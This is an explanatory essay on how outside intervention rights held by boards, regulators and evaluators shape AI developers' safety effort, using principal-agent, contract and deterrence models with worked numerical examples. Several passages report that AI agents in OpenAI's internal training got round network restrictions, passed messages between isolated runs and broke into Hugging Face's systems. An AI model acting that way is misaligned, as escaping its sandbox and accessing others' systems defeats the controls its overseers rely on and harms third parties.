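# How outside intervention rights over AI developers affect their safety effort

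## What are outside intervention rights, and who holds them over AI developers?

An outside intervention right is a formal power to change what a company does, held by a person or body that does not run the company day to day. For example, OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee of directors from outside its management who can halt the release of a new model. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which closed the state's review of OpenAI's restructuring, allows them to do so even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

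A power like this can correct a bad decision after managers have made it. It also affects how much work they put into safety beforehand, because they know the committee could step in. They may work harder so that the model passes, or they may do less and rely on the committee to catch their mistakes.

An outside party is anyone who does not run the developer but can affect its decisions, such as a non-executive board, a trust, an investor, a lender, a government, an auditor or an insurer. The manager is whoever runs the developer and chooses its safety effort, meaning the money, staff, computing power, time and management attention it devotes to reducing the chance or size of harm. Monitoring means gathering information about the developer's conduct, with or without the power to act on it.

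OpenAI's committee is "outside" only in a broad sense, because its members sit on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call for outside checkers whom the developer neither pays nor commands. They conclude that at most laboratories such people can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. The broader sense is more useful for studying incentives, because a manager who needs a director's consent faces much the same problem as one who needs a regulator's.

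### Why nobody can simply order safety effort

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem: one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it, but cannot fully see what the agent does. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives the examples of a chief executive who serves a board and a doctor who treats a patient. In the simplest version of his model, the agent chooses an effort *e*, but the principal sees only a result, *x = e + ε*, where *ε* stands for luck and measurement error. A good result may therefore come from hard work or from luck. The principal can still pay by results, but a cautious agent wants compensation for bearing risks he does not control, so the best available contract usually gives up some effort to reduce that risk.

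If *x* is a developer's safety record and serious accidents are rare anyway, a year without one is weak evidence of care. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an extra signal improves the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that the result does not. A noisy signal can meet that standard, so even a patchy record of who objected to a release, and when, is worth having. A second count of the same accidents is not, because it adds no new information about the developer's care.

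AI adds another layer of delegation. In quevivasbien's *An economic model for AI governance*, a short theoretical sketch, the public depends on a manager whose aims may differ from its own, and the manager depends on an AI system that he can steer only through a proxy for what he wants. The manager can therefore try hard and still get a bad outcome.

The outside party could write only part of the required effort into a contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) is about the goals that designers give to AI systems, but it draws on ordinary commercial law and economics to explain why contracts leave gaps. Drafters cannot think of every circumstance, drafting and enforcement cost money, and some actions are "non-contractible" because nobody can observe them or because a court could not verify them at reasonable cost.

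All of these problems apply to safety effort. A contract can require a number of safety staff or a share of computing power, but it cannot easily require the manager to pay attention, or to give the safety team good people rather than the ones no other team wanted. The hazards also change faster than contracts do. A contract written in 2024 would probably not have covered the incidents at OpenAI that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in the company's internal training and tests got round network restrictions, passed messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate, and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

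Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrates the effect of such gaps with a power plant that builds next to a coal mine. The two sign a long contract on the quantity, quality and price of coal, but coal has many potential impurities and nobody can list them all in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the one that matters. The contract may allow the mine to deliver ashy coal, and the mine can charge a high price to stop. The outcome then depends on who has the right to decide what the contract left open. Hart calls this the residual control right, and the plant could have secured it by buying the mine at the start.

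An intervention right gives an outsider part of the residual control over a developer, meaning control over decisions that a contract leaves open. The OpenAI memorandum fits this theory rather well. It sets no safety budget or headcount, and its clauses mostly specify who may approve decisions, make appointments, attend meetings and halt releases. The power to stop a release that the risk thresholds would allow makes most sense if the parties expected the thresholds to miss something.

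### What the rights allow their holders to do

The rights fall into five kinds.

- See information. The chair of OpenAI's committee may attend every board meeting of OpenAI's operating company, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the people its conduct affects). Without some further power, this is only monitoring.
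- Veto a decision before it takes effect. The committee's power over releases is a veto. OpenAI's nonprofit parent also has one over any change to the company's stated mission.
- Appoint or remove leaders. The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- Withdraw a product that is already on the market. Among outside parties this is mostly a power of governments.
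- Withhold money, or take it back.

The first four differ in timing. A veto works before release and a withdrawal works after it, which is too late for some decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain it beforehand. For example, a developer can switch off a chatbot on its own servers but cannot recall a model that other people have already downloaded.

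Lenders and investors have different means of intervening. Hart describes how a lender can threaten to seize and sell a borrower's assets, which gives the borrower a reason to pay. He also cites a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of start-up deals in information technology, software and telecommunications, where investors often gained control of votes or the board if earnings or net worth fell below a fixed level. Courts can check earnings but have no comparable figure for safety effort, so an investor who cared about safety would probably need a permanent board seat or veto instead of an automatic trigger.

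### Formal and real authority

Someone can hold the right to make a decision without actually controlling it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In the paper's model, information determines who has real authority. The principal has probability *E* of learning for herself what the possible projects are worth, and the agent has probability *e*. If the principal learns this, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent learns this, she approves the agent's recommendation because she might choose something worse herself. The agent therefore has real authority with probability *(1 − E) × e*.

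Suppose, using invented numbers, that a committee can judge one proposal in five for itself and a manager knows what he is proposing nine times in ten. The committee will approve the manager's choice without being able to judge it 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), even though it has the formal right to refuse every proposal.

This result holds only if the two sides' interests overlap enough for the manager's recommendation to be worth following. A committee that thinks releasing an unexamined model could be a disaster may do better to refuse, in which case its ignorance leads it to block models rather than approve them.

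Aghion and Tirole also identify conditions that shift real authority towards the agent, including a principal with too much to oversee, urgent decisions, and several principals who must all agree before they intervene. The first two probably apply to frontier AI developers because they release new systems frequently, but this is an inference from the paper's model and nobody has measured it.

OpenAI's committee shows how hard it is to judge real authority from outside. When OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, it wrote that company leadership would brief the members on safety evaluations for major releases, so much of their information comes from the people whose decisions they review. The 2025 memorandum widened the chair's access. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, added Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for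 AI Standards and Innovation. In the model, a member who can assess the evidence himself raises *E*.

Whether the committee has ever used its power is unknown. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays" of releases until the company had put certain protections in place, but declined to say whether it had ever had to halt or mitigate one. The memorandum uses the stronger word "require". Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a stop as only a claim until it has been used or tested. That standard is fair, but the absence of known stops is weak evidence either way, because managers might be ignoring the veto or might fear it enough to fix problems first. Counting the decisions that changed after a challenge, the measure Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer, would help distinguish these cases.

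Real authority can come from sources other than information. OpenAI's board used its formal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days after pressure from investors and staff (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*).

### Who holds which right

Outside parties also differ in how much they gain or lose from a release. The table shows the usual pattern, with gains and losses inferred from each party's position rather than measured.

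| Outside party | Usual right | Gain from a release | Loss if the release goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executive directors and trusts | Veto major decisions; appoint or remove leaders | Credit for success; money only if they own shares | Blame, and perhaps their seat |
| Shareholders | Elect directors; veto some corporate actions | Profit and a higher share price | At most what they invested |
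| Lenders | Refuse new loans; seize assets after a default | Surer repayment, but no share of extra profit | The unpaid part of the loan |
| Governments | Demand information; impose penalties; in some places order a withdrawal | Taxes, jobs and national advantage | Harm to the public; political blame |
| Auditors and evaluators | See records and models; report findings | Fees and further access | Reputation, if they missed the hazard |

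Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however much harm their company causes. In start-ups, they often have considerable power. Fan and Nguyen describe the standard arrangement, in which venture capital firms take preferred shares and board seats, and through the board can hire and fire senior managers and approve budgets.

Governments are not neutral either. The memorandum that gives California's Attorney General advance notice of changes to OpenAI's mission opens with recitals about the thousands of jobs the company has created and the more than a billion dollars a year it brings to the state.

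Few AI developers have given their boards powers like those of OpenAI's committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 companies and found that only three had board-level oversight of risk. Chief executives mostly kept wide discretion over whether to release models. Only Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had a clear additional oversight body outside its board, which was a trust.

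Public authorities had less power to intervene. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026), no institution could compel a frontier laboratory to modify, delay or withdraw a model, and California's law SB 53 required developers to report incidents but gave the state no authority over deployment. The European Union's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. The paper's claim that no institution had such power holds only if OpenAI's committee is counted as part of the laboratory, which is reasonable.

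Evaluators can mostly examine AI developers' models and speak about what they find, or look and warn, in the terms of Rosenbacke and colleagues. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test or study AI models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

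### Effort, hazardous releases and harm

The question of whether intervention rights "make AI safer" combines three outcomes that need to be measured separately: the manager's safety effort, the chance that a hazardous model is released, and the total harm that follows. An insurance example in Holmström's lecture shows the difference. A householder's precautions lower the chance of a break-in but don't affect how much damage a burglar does once inside.

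For an AI developer, the chance of a hazardous release is the chance that the manager proposes a hazardous model multiplied by the chance that nobody stops it. Suppose the manager proposes a hazardous model 10% of the time when there is no outside check. If a committee with a veto catches three in four hazardous models, but the manager relaxes so much that the 10% doubles to 20%, the chance of a hazardous release is 20% × ¼, or 5%. Releases are then safer even though the manager puts in less effort. If the committee catches only one in four, the chance is 20% × ¾, or 15%, and the public would have been better off without the committee.

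Total harm also depends on how much damage a hazardous model does once it is released, on how often an outside party blocks a safe model and deprives people of its benefits, and on what rivals do. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that if one company pauses while the others continue, it may lose its place at the frontier and leave the world no safer. Some harm also happens before release, when a veto over releases does not apply. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, did so during OpenAI's internal training and evaluations.

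## How can the threat of intervention raise a developer's safety effort?

A manager who neglects safety saves time and money immediately, but most of the harm from an accident falls on other people. An outside party that can block or punish a hazardous release gives the manager more reason to invest in safety, because a manager who neglects it could lose the release. This is the strongest argument for giving outsiders power over AI developers. It rests mostly on economic models, so its strength depends on their assumptions.

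### Why managers do too little when nobody can step in

The manager bears some of the harm from an accident, but not all of it. Customers may leave, courts may award damages and his reputation will probably suffer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which is about liability insurance for AI developers, lists several reasons why a company might still take too little care. It may be "judgment-proof", meaning that it could not pay full damages even if a court ordered it to. Competition and managers' interest in short-term profits can also distort its choices. Spillovers from safety research are another possible reason. If rivals can copy a safety technique for free, the developer that paid to invent it gets only part of the benefit.

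Customers who want safe products correct some of this, but probably not all. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier pays for safety work first and bargains over its fees afterwards. A safer model lets the supplier charge more, but its customers keep part of the gain, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. For example, if bargaining gave the supplier half the gain, it would turn down safety work that cost $60 and was worth $100 in total to everyone in the market.

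In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment in safety, although a strict one cuts profits and may drive the supplier out of the market. This result depends on the set-up, since weak rules could lower investment in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had a single customer and no competition. Tsoy's model also covers only lesser failures, such as toxic output or bad advice. The shortfall in safety investment is probably larger for catastrophes, because most of the victims would not be customers.

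### The release example

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, a developer has a model to release. The manager chooses a safety effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that the model turns out to be safe. Effort costs him *c·e²/2*, so each extra step costs more than the one before. Releasing the model is worth *B* to him, but if he releases a hazardous model he loses *L*, the part of the harm that he bears.

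With no outside party he always releases the model, and his expected payoff is

*B − (1 − e)·L − c·e²/2*.

The developer gets *B* however careful he is, so only *L* gives him a reason to take care. He adds effort until its marginal benefit, *L*, equals its marginal cost, *c·e*, so he chooses *e = L/c*. With *B* = 60, *L* = 20 and *c* = 100, he chooses *e* = 0.2 and releases a hazardous model 80% of the time. If a hazardous release caused a total harm of 80 and he had to pay for all of it, he would choose *e* = 0.8.

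Now add an outside party that catches and blocks a hazardous model with probability *p* and may also impose a penalty *F*. A safe model still earns the manager *B*. A hazardous one earns him *B − L* if it gets through and costs him *F* if it does not. His expected payoff becomes

*e·B + (1 − e)·[(1 − p)(B − L) − p·F] − c·e²/2*.

The benefit of a little more effort is now the difference between what a safe model and a hazardous model bring him, which works out as *L + p(B − L + F)*. Setting this equal to *c·e* gives

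*e = [L + p(B − L + F)] / c*,

as long as the result is no higher than 1.

| Outside power | Effort | Chance of a hazardous release | Manager's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | 42 |
| *p* = 0.5, no penalty | 0.4 | 0.3 | 28 |
| *p* = 0.5, *F* = 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 22.5 |
| *p* = 0.25, *F* = 80 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 22.5 |

Even without a penalty, a veto that works half the time doubles the manager's effort from 0.2 to 0.4, because when a hazardous release is blocked he loses the 40 he would have made by getting away with it. The chance of a hazardous release falls from 0.8 to 0.3, mostly because of the blocking itself. If the manager had kept his effort at 0.2, the veto would still have cut the chance to 0.4, so his extra effort accounts for only the remaining 0.1. A drop in hazardous releases after a board gained a veto would therefore not be enough to show that managers were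 taking more care.

The veto also makes the manager put more effort into safety when the release has a higher commercial value, *B*, which has no effect on effort without oversight. With *p* at 0.5 and no penalty, raising *B* from 60 to 100 raises effort from 0.4 to 0.6, because the manager has more to lose from a veto. The formula treats *p* as fixed, but in practice the outside party would also face more pressure to allow a more valuable release.

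A manager may resist oversight that makes the public safer, because the veto lowers his payoff by 14 even if he never pays a fine.

The argument assumes that the outside party never blocks a safe model by mistake, and that *L* is smaller than *B + F*, so a block always hurts the manager instead of sparing him a bigger loss. Effort can fall if either assumption is false.

### Detection and penalties

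The roles of *p* and *F* are familiar from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time. Offences therefore fall when either the chance of conviction or the punishment rises. If offenders care only about the average outcome, a 10% rise in either reduces offences by the same amount. Offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction, and those who dislike it respond more to the punishment.

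Becker cites two studies of seven serious crimes across American states. Crime was lower where conviction was more likely or punishment was harsher, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the stronger association. These are correlations from the 1960s about crimes such as robbery and car theft, so they are weak evidence about company executives.

Detection takes police and court time, while a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. Becker shows that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society could save money by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. The last row of the table applies this to the release example. If the outside party halves its detection rate to 0.25, it has to raise the penalty from 20 to 80 to keep effort at 0.5. But the chance of a hazardous release still rises from 0.25 to 0.375, because the outside party misses more of the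 hazardous models. Police arrest a thief after the theft, but a veto can prevent the harm, so a higher penalty is a poor substitute for better detection.

Fines also work less well when accidents are rare. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for Indian data-protection law. A company complies when the yearly cost is less than *ρ(F + L)*, where *ρ* is the chance that a breach happens and the regulator detects and punishes it, *F* is the fine, and *L* is the reputational loss. With a compliance cost of 10 crore rupees (100 million), a maximum fine of 250 crore and a reputational loss of 100 crore, complying pays if *ρ* is above about 3%. The paper concludes that the constraint is the regulator's ability to detect breaches, since the fines are already large.

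That conclusion suits data breaches, which are fairly common, better than it suits disasters. Suppose a careless company had a one in a thousand chance of an accident each year and the regulator always caught it. The fine and the reputational loss would then have to exceed 10,000 crore rupees to justify the same compliance cost, and many companies could not pay that much. Detection after the event is already perfect in this example, so improving it would not help. A check before release can catch the neglect before an accident happens.

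### Control that moves when things go wrong

An outside party can also threaten to take decisions away from the manager. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) explains a 1992 model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which an entrepreneur and an investor agree in advance who will have control in which circumstances. The investor cares only about money, but the entrepreneur also gets private benefits from the project, such as satisfaction or a better reputation, which he cannot share with the investor.

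In Hart's example, the entrepreneur has a 10% share and gets a private benefit worth $100 from keeping the project going. If closing the project would save $200, it should close, but the entrepreneur would keep it going because he would gain only $20 from closing it and lose his $100 benefit. The investor would close it. If closing would save only $80, the project should continue, but the investor would still close it because she ignores the private benefit. In the model, the investor therefore gets control in the circumstances where ignoring the private benefit does the least damage, and the entrepreneur gets control in the others, as long as the investor can still expect to recover her money.

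A similar arrangement for an AI developer would leave ordinary decisions to the manager and give an outside party control when there are signs of danger, such as a failed safety test. Venture capital contracts often work roughly this way, with investors taking control when a company does badly. In the 213 investments that Kaplan and Strömberg studied, investors also gave up most of their control rights if a company did very well.

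Hart points out that the Aghion–Bolton model does not require control to pass to the investor in bad times. A successful start-up may outgrow its founder, in which case the investor should have control in good times. Hart suggests that control passes to the investor in bad times because of the entrepreneur's effort, which the model leaves out. An entrepreneur has little reason to work for success if he would lose his job by succeeding.

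Other theoretical work gives this pattern some support. In a model by Yerramilli (2011), where one side may use its control to extract better terms from the other, the best arrangement is always either that the investor has control throughout or that the manager keeps it only after good performance. However, Vauhkonen (2002) shows in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* that Aghion and Bolton's main result on shifting control holds only under an additional condition.

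To raise safety effort, the trigger for intervention should be something the manager can avoid by taking care. A right to intervene whenever a model is very capable would not deter carelessness, because careful and careless managers would face the same intervention. There may be other good reasons to have such a right.

A trigger also gives the manager a reason to hide the warning signs. Hart mentions the reverse case, an entrepreneur who wastes money to make good results look bad because success would cost him his job. If the manager in the release example could lower the chance of detection from 0.5 to 0.4 without changing his effort, he would gain 2.4 with no penalty and 3 with a penalty of 20. Heavier penalties therefore encourage concealment as well as care.

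### The manager's career

A manager who loses his job, or whose mistakes become public, may struggle to find a comparable job. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström 1999) models how this prospect affects his effort. Each period's output is *y = θ + a + ε*, where *θ* is the manager's talent, *a* is his effort and *ε* is luck. Nobody knows his talent exactly, so employers estimate it from his past output and pay him accordingly. He therefore works hard to look talented. Employers expect this and allow for it, so he doesn't fool them, but if he slacked, he would look less talented than he is.

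The incentive is stronger when each result has more effect on employers' opinions. For example, suppose one year's output is as precise a guide to talent as employers' initial belief. Employers then give it half the weight when they revise their opinion. If it is only a tenth as precise, they give it about 9%. They would probably give very little weight to a record of rare accidents, so on its own such a record creates little pressure.

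Outside parties who inspect a developer and publish what they find can make the manager's work easier to judge, which could raise his effort even if they cannot block anything. In the release example, damage to his career after a hazardous release would be part of *L*, and damage to it after a public block would be part of *F*. An outside party that cannot issue fines may therefore still be able to penalize him.

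This pressure tends to fade. If the manager's talent never changes, employers eventually learn it and his effort falls towards zero, but if it keeps changing, his effort settles at a level no higher than the efficient one. A well-known chief executive may therefore feel less of this pressure than a new one. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some errors in Holmström's mathematics, but the results stayed qualitatively the same.

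Career concerns can also reduce safety. In another part of Holmström's paper, a risk-averse manager avoids projects that would clearly reveal his ability and prefers those whose failure he could blame on something else. Such a manager might avoid a demanding safety test for the same reason. And if employers in the AI industry mostly reward fast releases, career concerns will draw his attention away from safety. *Assessing Managerial Ability* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2017), a review of research on the subject, also concludes that continual assessment of managers creates both good and bad incentives. We cannot tell from the theory alone which are stronger among the people who run AI developers.

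### What has to be true for the threat to work

To block a hazardous model, an outside party has to recognise the hazard, decide to act on it and enforce that decision. In the release example, *p* is the probability that it does all three. If the outside party succeeds at each step 80% of the time, *p* is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, as in the example. If it succeeds at each step only half the time, *p* is 0.125. The manager then chooses an effort of 0.25, barely above the 0.2 they would choose with no oversight, and the chance of a hazardous release is still about 66%.

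Recognising a hazard is difficult because the manager usually knows more about the model than those who might intervene. In quevivasbien's sketch of AI governance, the public influences the manager through payments that depend on the outcome, with penalties treated as negative payments. The basic version assumes that the public and the manager have the same beliefs about how an AI system will respond to its instructions, which quevivasbien accepts is untrue in some important cases. The assumption is also likely to be false for a committee that relies on briefings from management, as OpenAI's partly does.

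The outside party must also be willing to act. By the time a committee reviews a finished model, the developer has already spent the money to train it, and a block will upset investors, staff and customers. A committee that promised to be strict may then prefer to let the model through, and a manager who expects this will give the promise less weight. Hart describes a related problem in companies with many small shareholders. A shareholder who tries to improve the management puts in all the time but shares the benefit with the others, so each shareholder does too little. Investors who profit from a release have an even more direct reason not to intervene.

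Finally, the outside party has to withstand the reaction to its intervention. A manager who has seen an outside party lose such a conflict, as OpenAI's directors did after firing Sam Altman in 2023, will probably expect a lower *p* next time, even if the party's formal rights stay the same.

The manager chooses his effort based on what he believes *p* to be, but the true *p* determines how many hazardous models get through. Suppose the outside party catches half of them, but the manager thinks it will never catch any. He keeps his effort at 0.2, and the chance of a hazardous release is 0.4. If the outside party never acts but he fears it will, he chooses 0.4 and the chance is 0.6. A competent committee therefore has a reason to make its record known, while a weak one benefits from silence. It is thus unfortunate that the chair of OpenAI's committee would not say whether it had ever had to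 halt a release.

### Safety work that nobody checks

The release example treats safety effort as a single quantity, but real managers divide their attention among many kinds of safety work, and outside parties can see only some of it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of schools that pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics fear that these teachers will concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written communication. Some may cheat, as a South Carolina teacher did in 1989 when she passed test answers to her students to improve her own performance rating.

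Holmstrom and Milgrom's formal version is about a builder. The customer can measure whether he finishes on time but not his care over details, which is also essential. Both take up the builder's limited attention. He doesn't mind working, up to a point, so he will do some work for a flat fee and divide his attention as the customer asks. But if the customer offers any bonus for finishing on time, he puts all his attention into that and none into the details. In this model, that makes the job worthless to the customer, so the best contract contains no bonus.

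A developer could respond to a veto similarly. If the outside party bases its decision on published evaluations, the manager has a strong reason to make those results look good. He may move staff away from securing internal systems, or from looking for hazards that no test covers yet. The results would then improve without the developer becoming any safer. Reviewers who looked only at evaluations of finished models could easily have missed the weaknesses that let OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems, though this doesn't show that oversight caused the company to neglect them.

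How strongly to reward the visible work depends on what happens to the hidden work. When the manager is indifferent to risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward reduces to

*v − k·h*,

where *v* is the value of a little more visible work, *h* is the value of a little more hidden work, and *k* is the amount of hidden work that the manager gives up for each extra unit of visible work. Suppose *v* and *h* are both 1. If the two kinds of work compete for the same staff and *k* is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5. If building good tests also helps staff find hidden hazards, *k* might be −0.5, and the best reward rises to 1.5. But if hidden work is worth 3 and *k* is 0.5, the result is −0.5, so the outside party should discourage the visible work.

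The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is about pay, not safety. For example, electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory because they expect employees to have weaker sales incentives than independent representatives. It does not show whether *k* is positive or negative in an AI laboratory.

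The case for weak incentives also depends on the agent doing some of the hidden work anyway. A manager who cares about safety for his own reasons may do better under light oversight that does not push him towards particular tests. One who doesn't care will neglect the hidden work even under light oversight, so strict checks would at least get him to do the visible work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, with stronger incentives for the easily measured ones. A developer could have one team run the release tests and another look for unknown hazards, and judge only the testing team by its results, so that the hazard team doesn't chase scores. However, the manager would still divide money and computing power between the teams, and could favor the testing team because its work is easier to measure.

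Their other remedy is to restrict whatever competes with the hidden work. For a developer, this might mean reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety research or ending bonuses for early releases. An outside party could also make unannounced checks in areas the manager does not expect, giving him some reason to look after every area. Trials of workplace inspections can test whether checks change behaviour in this way, which is only an assumption in a model.

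## How can the same threat lower safety effort?

An outside party with power over releases can also give a manager reasons to take less care. It may protect him from his own mistakes, or block safe models so often that he gains little by making a model safe. A manager who expects to be overruled may stop looking for better ideas, and one who fears for his job may stop telling his board about problems. None of the evidence here comes from AI developers. The arguments about protection and wrongful blocking rest on the release example, those about ideas and information rest on economic models of ordinary companies, and a further argument about resentment rests on laboratory experiments.

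### A veto as a safety net

In the release example, the veto raised effort because the manager would rather release a hazardous model than have it blocked. Some managers would prefer the block. Suppose the manager bears most of the harm himself, so that *L* is 90 instead of 20, while *B* stays at 60 and *c* at 100. A founder with all his wealth and reputation in the company might be in this position.

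With no oversight, the developer chooses an effort of 0.9 and releases a hazardous model 10% of the time. Suppose a committee then blocks half of all hazardous models and imposes no penalty. He loses 30 if he releases a hazardous model (60 − 90) but nothing if the committee blocks it, so his average loss from having one falls to 15. A safe model is now worth only 75 more to him than a hazardous one, down from 90. He therefore cuts his effort to 0.75, and the chance of a hazardous release rises from 10% to 12.5% (0.25 × 0.5).

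The threat lowers effort whenever *L* is greater than *B + F*, which is also exactly when the manager gains from having the committee. His expected payoff here rises from 10.5 to about 13.1, whereas the manager in the earlier example lost 14. A manager who asks for outside checks may therefore be sincere about the danger and still reduce his effort once he has them. He may also welcome oversight for other reasons, such as winning the public's trust, so his support for it is only a weak sign that he will reduce his effort.

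In this example, the chance of a hazardous release is highest, at 13.3%, when the committee catches a third of hazardous models. Once it catches more than two thirds, a hazardous release is less likely than it would be without the committee, even though the manager's effort keeps falling. At a detection rate of 80%, the manager chooses an effort of 0.66 and the chance of a hazardous release is 6.8%.

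A penalty also solves the problem. If the manager has to pay 30 whenever the committee blocks a hazardous model, a block is as bad for him as a release, and his effort returns to 0.9. The committee still catches half of the hazardous models, so the chance of a hazardous release falls to 5%.

The rescue effect is probably uncommon among large AI developers, because most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people. It also requires the committee to catch hazards that the manager has missed, since a manager with *L* above *B* would never knowingly release a hazardous model. Managers usually know more about their models than outsiders do, so the effect is most plausible for the narrow set of hazards that outsiders understand better, as when a government agency has secret information about weapons. A developer might then do little of its own testing and wait for the agency's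 verdict.

### When safe models get blocked

The release example has also assumed that the outside party never makes a false alarm, meaning that it never blocks a model that was in fact safe. Let it now block a safe model with probability *q*, and charge the penalty *F* for that too, since it cannot tell the difference. A safe model then brings the manager *B − q(B + F)* on average instead of *B*, and the formula for his effort becomes

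*e = [L + p(B − L + F) − q(B + F)] / c*.

The table uses the original numbers again (*B* = 60, *L* = 20, *c* = 100), with a committee that catches half of all hazardous models and imposes no penalty.

| Chance of blocking a safe model | Effort | Chance of a hazardous release | Chance of a safe release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| *q* = 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
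| *q* = 1/3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| *q* = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The manager puts in more effort than he would without oversight as long as the committee blocks fewer than one in three safe models. If it blocks one in two, his effort drops to 0.1, because the committee is then as likely to block a safe model as a hazardous one. The chance of a hazardous release still falls from 0.8 to 0.45, since half of all models are blocked. But the public also loses most of the safe models, and 90% of released models are hazardous, compared with 80% without oversight. Someone who cared only about the number of hazardous releases would still want this committee, but someone who cared about safety effort or the benefits of safe models would not.

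The veto's effect on effort depends on how well the committee tells safe models from hazardous ones. With no penalty, the veto raises effort only if *q/p* is below *(B − L)/B*, which is two thirds here. If the release were worth 100 instead of 60, the limit would be four fifths, so the committee could block safe models more often and the veto would still raise effort. A penalty raises effort only if *p* is greater than *q*. With *q* at 0.1, a penalty of 20 raises effort from 0.34 to 0.42. If the committee blocked safe models more often than hazardous ones, a penalty would reduce effort further.

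A stricter committee can usually catch more hazardous models, but it will also raise more false alarms. Suppose a tougher standard raises the catch rate *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 and the false-alarm rate *q* from 0.1 to 0.4. The manager's effort falls from 0.34 to 0.24, but the chance of a hazardous release still falls from 0.33 to about 0.23 because the committee blocks more of the hazardous models. Safety now depends less on the manager's effort and more on the accuracy of the committee's test.

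Adding more outside parties has a similar effect. Three independent committees that each catch half of the hazardous models and wrongly block a tenth of the safe ones would together catch 88% and wrongly block 27%. Effort would rise from 0.34 with one committee to about 0.39 with three. But if each caught only 30% and wrongly blocked 20%, effort would fall from 0.2 with one committee to 0.17 with three. Aghion and Tirole note that a conflict of interest among several people with vetoes may make it more likely that one of them uses a veto.

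An outside party may also threaten to block a model it knows is safe in order to get something it wants. Suppose it demands half of *B* for approving any release, and still catches half of the hazardous models. A safe model would bring the manager 30 instead of 60, and a hazardous one that it missed would bring him 10 instead of 40. He would choose an effort of 0.25, well below the 0.4 he would choose under an honest committee, because the outside party would take part of the reward for his safety work.

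A wrongly blocked model can usually be released later, which is the best reply to the worry about false alarms. If the manager can appeal, run more tests and release the model a few months later, he might lose 15 instead of 60 from a false alarm. Even if the committee at first blocked half of all safe models, his effort would then be about 0.33, as long as hazardous models stayed blocked. This reply is weaker for a small developer that would run out of money during the delay, or in a race where a release loses most of its value if it is three months late.

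### Why managers stop looking for good ideas

A false alarm wastes work the manager has already done. A manager who expects others to take over his decisions may not do the work in the first place, even if they choose well. *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm* (Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi, 1997) argues that tight control by shareholders can be efficient once a decision has come up but still do harm beforehand, because it is an "expropriation threat" to the manager that weakens his initiative and his willingness to invest in things no contract can specify.

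Their remedy is to spread shares among many small owners, who have little reason to check the manager's decisions. Suppose that checking a decision costs 5 and would be worth 100 to all the shareholders together. Someone with 30% of the shares would check, because her part of the gain is 30, but someone with 2% would not, because her part is only 2. Having many small owners therefore acts as a believable promise to leave the manager alone. An earlier discussion paper of theirs, also called *Large Shareholders, Monitoring and the Value of the Firm*, describes ownership structure as a commitment device of this kind. The best size for a large shareholder's stake balances the gains from closer monitoring against the loss of the manager's initiative.

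Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority shows how the loss comes about. The manager pays a private cost to learn what the projects are worth. His research makes no difference if the principal learns it too and picks her own favourite, so he searches only until his marginal cost equals

*(1 − E) × b*,

where *E* is again the chance that the principal is informed and *b* is what his favourite project is worth to him.

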